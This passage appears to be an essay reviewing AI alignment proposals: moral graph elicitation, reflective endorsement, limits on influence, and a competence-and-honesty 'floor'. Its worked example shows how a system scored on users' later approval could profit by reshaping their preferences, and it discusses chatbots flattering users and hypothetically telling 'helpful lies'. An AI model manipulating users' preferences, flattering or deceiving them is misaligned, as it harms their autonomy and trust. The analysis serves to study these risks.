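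They also criticize written principles. If a company instructs its chatbot to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, giving the answers, refusing, and explaining only the material could each count as helpful. The instruction doesn't determine which is best. When members of the public write the principles, they often contribute political slogans, and a system can't distinguish a slogan from the concern behind it.

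Their alternative is a "thick model of value", which they compare to a grammar because it restricts the form a value can take without saying which values people should have. A model might, for example, accept only criteria that a person treats as part of living well, which would exclude getting rich if she wants money only for what it buys. It might also require that a new value improve on an old one in a way she can recognise.

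The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure by Klingefjord and colleagues that draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants start with a verdict, such as telling her not to do it because the Bible forbids it. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good reply. People who began with that verdict eventually mentioned whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. The procedure records this criterion as the value and discards the verdict.

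Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. Their answers form a network called the moral graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values that participants as a group regard as wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

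Taylor's influence shows in the interview, which is designed to find what he calls standards of worth behind people's verdicts, and in the graph, which can represent a change of values as an improvement. But in his view, putting a value into words partly changes it. The participant who arrives at "trusted mentors" may have uncovered her deeper concern, or a tactful interviewer may have led her to a milder one.

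The result about fairness doesn't distinguish these possibilities, since people can think a process fair without thinking it understood them. The judgments about wisdom may also depend on participants' existing values, because people tend to see the true self in changes they approve of and probably see wisdom there too. A religious participant and a secular one could therefore draw arrows in opposite directions between the same two values, and the graph would depend on which kind of participant was more common in the sample.

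The restriction on form can also leave things out. The woman's brother loves his late nights because they are fun. A good interviewer might help him find a criterion, such as having an hour when nobody needs anything from him. If he couldn't name one, the procedure would have nothing to record, even though his delight is one of the most settled facts about him. Someone who wants only to help him sleep or enjoy himself would need to know about it.

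Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Moral Graph Elicitation ends with the graph, and using the winning values to produce a chatbot's answers would be a separate step. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system in ways people would endorse.

### Approval at the end

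Both methods assume that people's considered values stay stable long enough to be recorded. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from evidence that they don't. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values. They put Frankfurt's higher-order preferences in the third. All four layers change with age, mood, social company and use of technology, so a system that people use every day helps form the preferences it is meant to satisfy.

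Kanwal and Tran want such a system to improve a person's well-being, which they take to include objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. Nobody can observe well-being directly, so the system works from an estimate. Because the estimate may be wrong, and because the system could raise it by changing the person, they add conditions that any acceptable plan must meet. The one they call reflective endorsement is

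*D*(*τ*; *θ*) ≤ *ε*

where *τ* is everything that happened to the person over the period, *θ* is her preferences at the end of it, and *ε* is the amount of dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. *D* is high if, looking back, she would have preferred some readily available alternative.

If an assistant manages the late-night viewer's phone for a month, she might later rate the month 6 out of 10 and think a month with fewer videos would have been a 9. The difference between the ratings, *D*, is then 3, and a tolerance of 1 would rule the month out. This condition is better than counting clicks, which might have been highest in that same month. It also allows things that are unpleasant at the time but that she is glad of afterwards, such as a week without the phone.

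Kanwal and Tran report no experiment. They leave *D* and the tolerance for others to specify, and they acknowledge that these choices involve value judgments. Their condition also uses whatever preferences she has at the end, whether or not she has examined them, so she could be satisfied with the month without having thought about it.

### Changing the judge

The main objection to scoring a system by people's endorsement is that the system can change what they endorse. Someone who has come to love late nights will endorse them, and it might be easier for a system to make her love them than to give her evenings she already had reason to approve of. This can happen without the designers intending it or the system deceiving anyone, as long as the system keeps whatever methods raise its score.

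Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave this problem a mathematical form that Kanwal and Tran take up. In the usual model, a system's actions change the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll's team let the system's actions change the reward function too.

An invented example with two states shows what follows. The woman is either in a state in which she wants rest or in one in which she loves videos. She starts out wanting rest. Each night for ten nights, the system can leave her alone, offer her half an hour of videos, or push videos on her until two. Pushing them once turns her into someone who loves them, and nothing turns her back. The two versions of her would score a night like this:

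| What the system does | Score if she wants rest | Score if she loves videos |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 6 | 2 |
| Offers half an hour | 7 | 4 |
| Pushes videos until two | 1 | 10 |

Over ten nights, offering half an hour a night scores 70 by the woman's original preference for rest, which it leaves unchanged. Pushing scores only 10 by that preference, but by the end she loves videos, and by her final preferences the ten nights score 100. If the system instead scores each night by her preferences at the time, pushing gets 1 + (9 × 10) = 91. So it should offer half an hour if her original preferences count, and push if either her current or her final ones do.

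The condition of reflective endorsement fares worse. After ten nights of pushing, she can think of nothing she would have preferred, so her dissatisfaction is zero. If the system leaves her alone, she still wants rest, but she would have preferred the half hour by 70 to 60, so her dissatisfaction is 10. With a tolerance of 5, the condition forbids leaving her alone and permits the pushing.

Using a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. A man who joins a choir to please his wife and comes to love singing would have given the year a low score in advance, and it would be absurd to let that score stand. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll's team showed that existing methods already favour preferences from different times. Inferring goals from demonstrations favours people's early preferences, training on their feedback favours later ones, and recommender systems favour whatever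 engages them now. Each choice can go wrong, either by holding people to their old preferences or by rewarding the system for changing them.

### Limits on influence

Carroll's team proposed accepting only plans that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In the example, half an hour a night passes, since it beats leaving her alone by 70 to 60 if she wants rest and by 40 to 20 if she loves videos. Pushing fails if she wants rest. But the rule is very cautious, because if she wanted rest and scored the half hour at 5 instead of 7, it would fail too, and only doing nothing would remain. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing, since that always passes.

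They propose several conditions to go with reflective endorsement. One limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. This is a good aim in most cases, but it offers little protection here, because a push strong enough to change all four layers would leave her with no conflict. Another forbids the system from increasing people's factual errors, but a system can recommend funny videos without telling any lies. A third requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This would count against pushing, since the change is permanent, but only while the system remains unsure.

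The main condition limits influence by comparing a person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. If wanting rest is scored 0 and loving videos 1, leaving her alone keeps her at 0, while pushing her toward videos puts her at a distance of 1 from the baseline for nine nights, a total of 9. A designer who allowed a total of 3 would rule out pushing her. Kanwal and Tran add a cap on the distance at each step, which they call a limit on the speed of change. As written, it caps how far she may be from the baseline on any one night, so it would also stop a slow drift once it had gone far enough.

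The limit depends heavily on the baseline. If the woman's other apps would turn her into someone who loves videos anyway, the baseline moves to 1, and an assistant that helps her keep wanting rest counts as the one influencing her. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. They would instead compare a teaching system with a human tutor. That seems sensible, but choosing the comparison means deciding beforehand which changes in a person are acceptable.

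A limit on the amount of change also doesn't take into account whether the person asked for it. If the woman tells the assistant that she wants to stop craving videos, it should be free to change her a good deal, and if she doesn't, even a small nudge may be unwelcome. Edelman and colleagues offer a more discriminating test by asking whether she would see the new value as correcting an error or omission in the old one. The man in the choir could say that he used to think singing was for show-offs and was wrong. The woman whom the system has pushed may have no such explanation. But a system that talks with her every day could easily supply one, and Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to tell what users think from suggestions they have only accepted.

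### Goals that don't depend on approval

If people's approval is so easy to influence, developers could stop treating it as the target. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue for this in *Position*, and also argue that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. They propose that AI systems aim at competence, meaning getting a person's problem solved, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values would decide things like tone and custom, and real trade-offs such as growth against conservation, but could never override this "floor".

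Kazeev and Phan's strongest evidence is that chatbots flatter their users. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but raters reward answers that agree with them, so models trained on ratings learn to agree. A target such as accuracy doesn't have this weakness, because a forecast is right or wrong whatever the user thinks of it. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit rather than one goal among others, because a system that pursued only good outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies. It might exaggerate how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They would forbid this even if people, on reflection, approved of being deceived for their own good, so they also reject Yudkowsky's proposal as the final authority.

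Some of their evidence about people's values is less convincing. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common, and treat this as a value that an AI system would have to copy. But people can hate a practice they report as common. Other figures they cite are more relevant, such as the finding that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon thought taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. They also report that about 80% of young children worldwide suffer violent discipline in a given month, while about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. The figures describe different groups, but they suggest that a system trained on what adults endorse would approve of less violence than one trained on what adults do.

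Kazeev and Phan rely on endorsement more than their thesis suggests. They defend the floor partly as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they want to encounter. They also recommend that systems learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. They say that each part of the floor has an external check, so the floor doesn't depend on anyone's approval. This second defence is stronger, but it covers only the floor.

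The floor doesn't settle the woman's case. A system could push videos on her without saying anything false or breaking any law. Whether it is competent depends on her goal, which Kazeev and Phan let her decide. They do list late-night viewing among the habits caused by products built to exploit in-the-moment choices, and they deny that it reveals a preference for losing sleep. They are probably right about her, but her brother watches just as late. To tell the two cases apart, Kazeev and Phan would have to ask each sibling what he or she approves of.

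### An untried comparison

To test whether endorsement is the better target, researchers would need to train one system on people's endorsed preferences and another on their immediate choices, then compare them. Blair and colleagues didn't do this because both of their language models learned from people's explained judgments, with or without further reflection. Their neural networks learned from plain labels, but those labels were collected after the reflective conversation. Edelman and colleagues propose a research programme, and Kanwal and Tran propose a framework, but neither team trained a system. The Twitter audit relied on quick ratings of tweets, which aren't endorsements.

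Such a comparison would also need a measure of success that does not favour either system. Scoring both by people's considered opinions would give an advantage to the system trained on those opinions, and scoring by clicks would favour the other. Researchers could ask people to write down, before the trial and again at the end, what they would count as a good result. They could also look at decisions that require giving something up, such as whether to pay to keep the assistant or to limit its use.

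If the assistant trained on endorsements did better by both standards, its influence on the users would be unlikely to explain the result. If it did better only when judged by their later opinions, the users might have learned something from it, or it might simply have persuaded them. Interviews about what changed their minds would help distinguish the two, as long as the assistant didn't conduct them.
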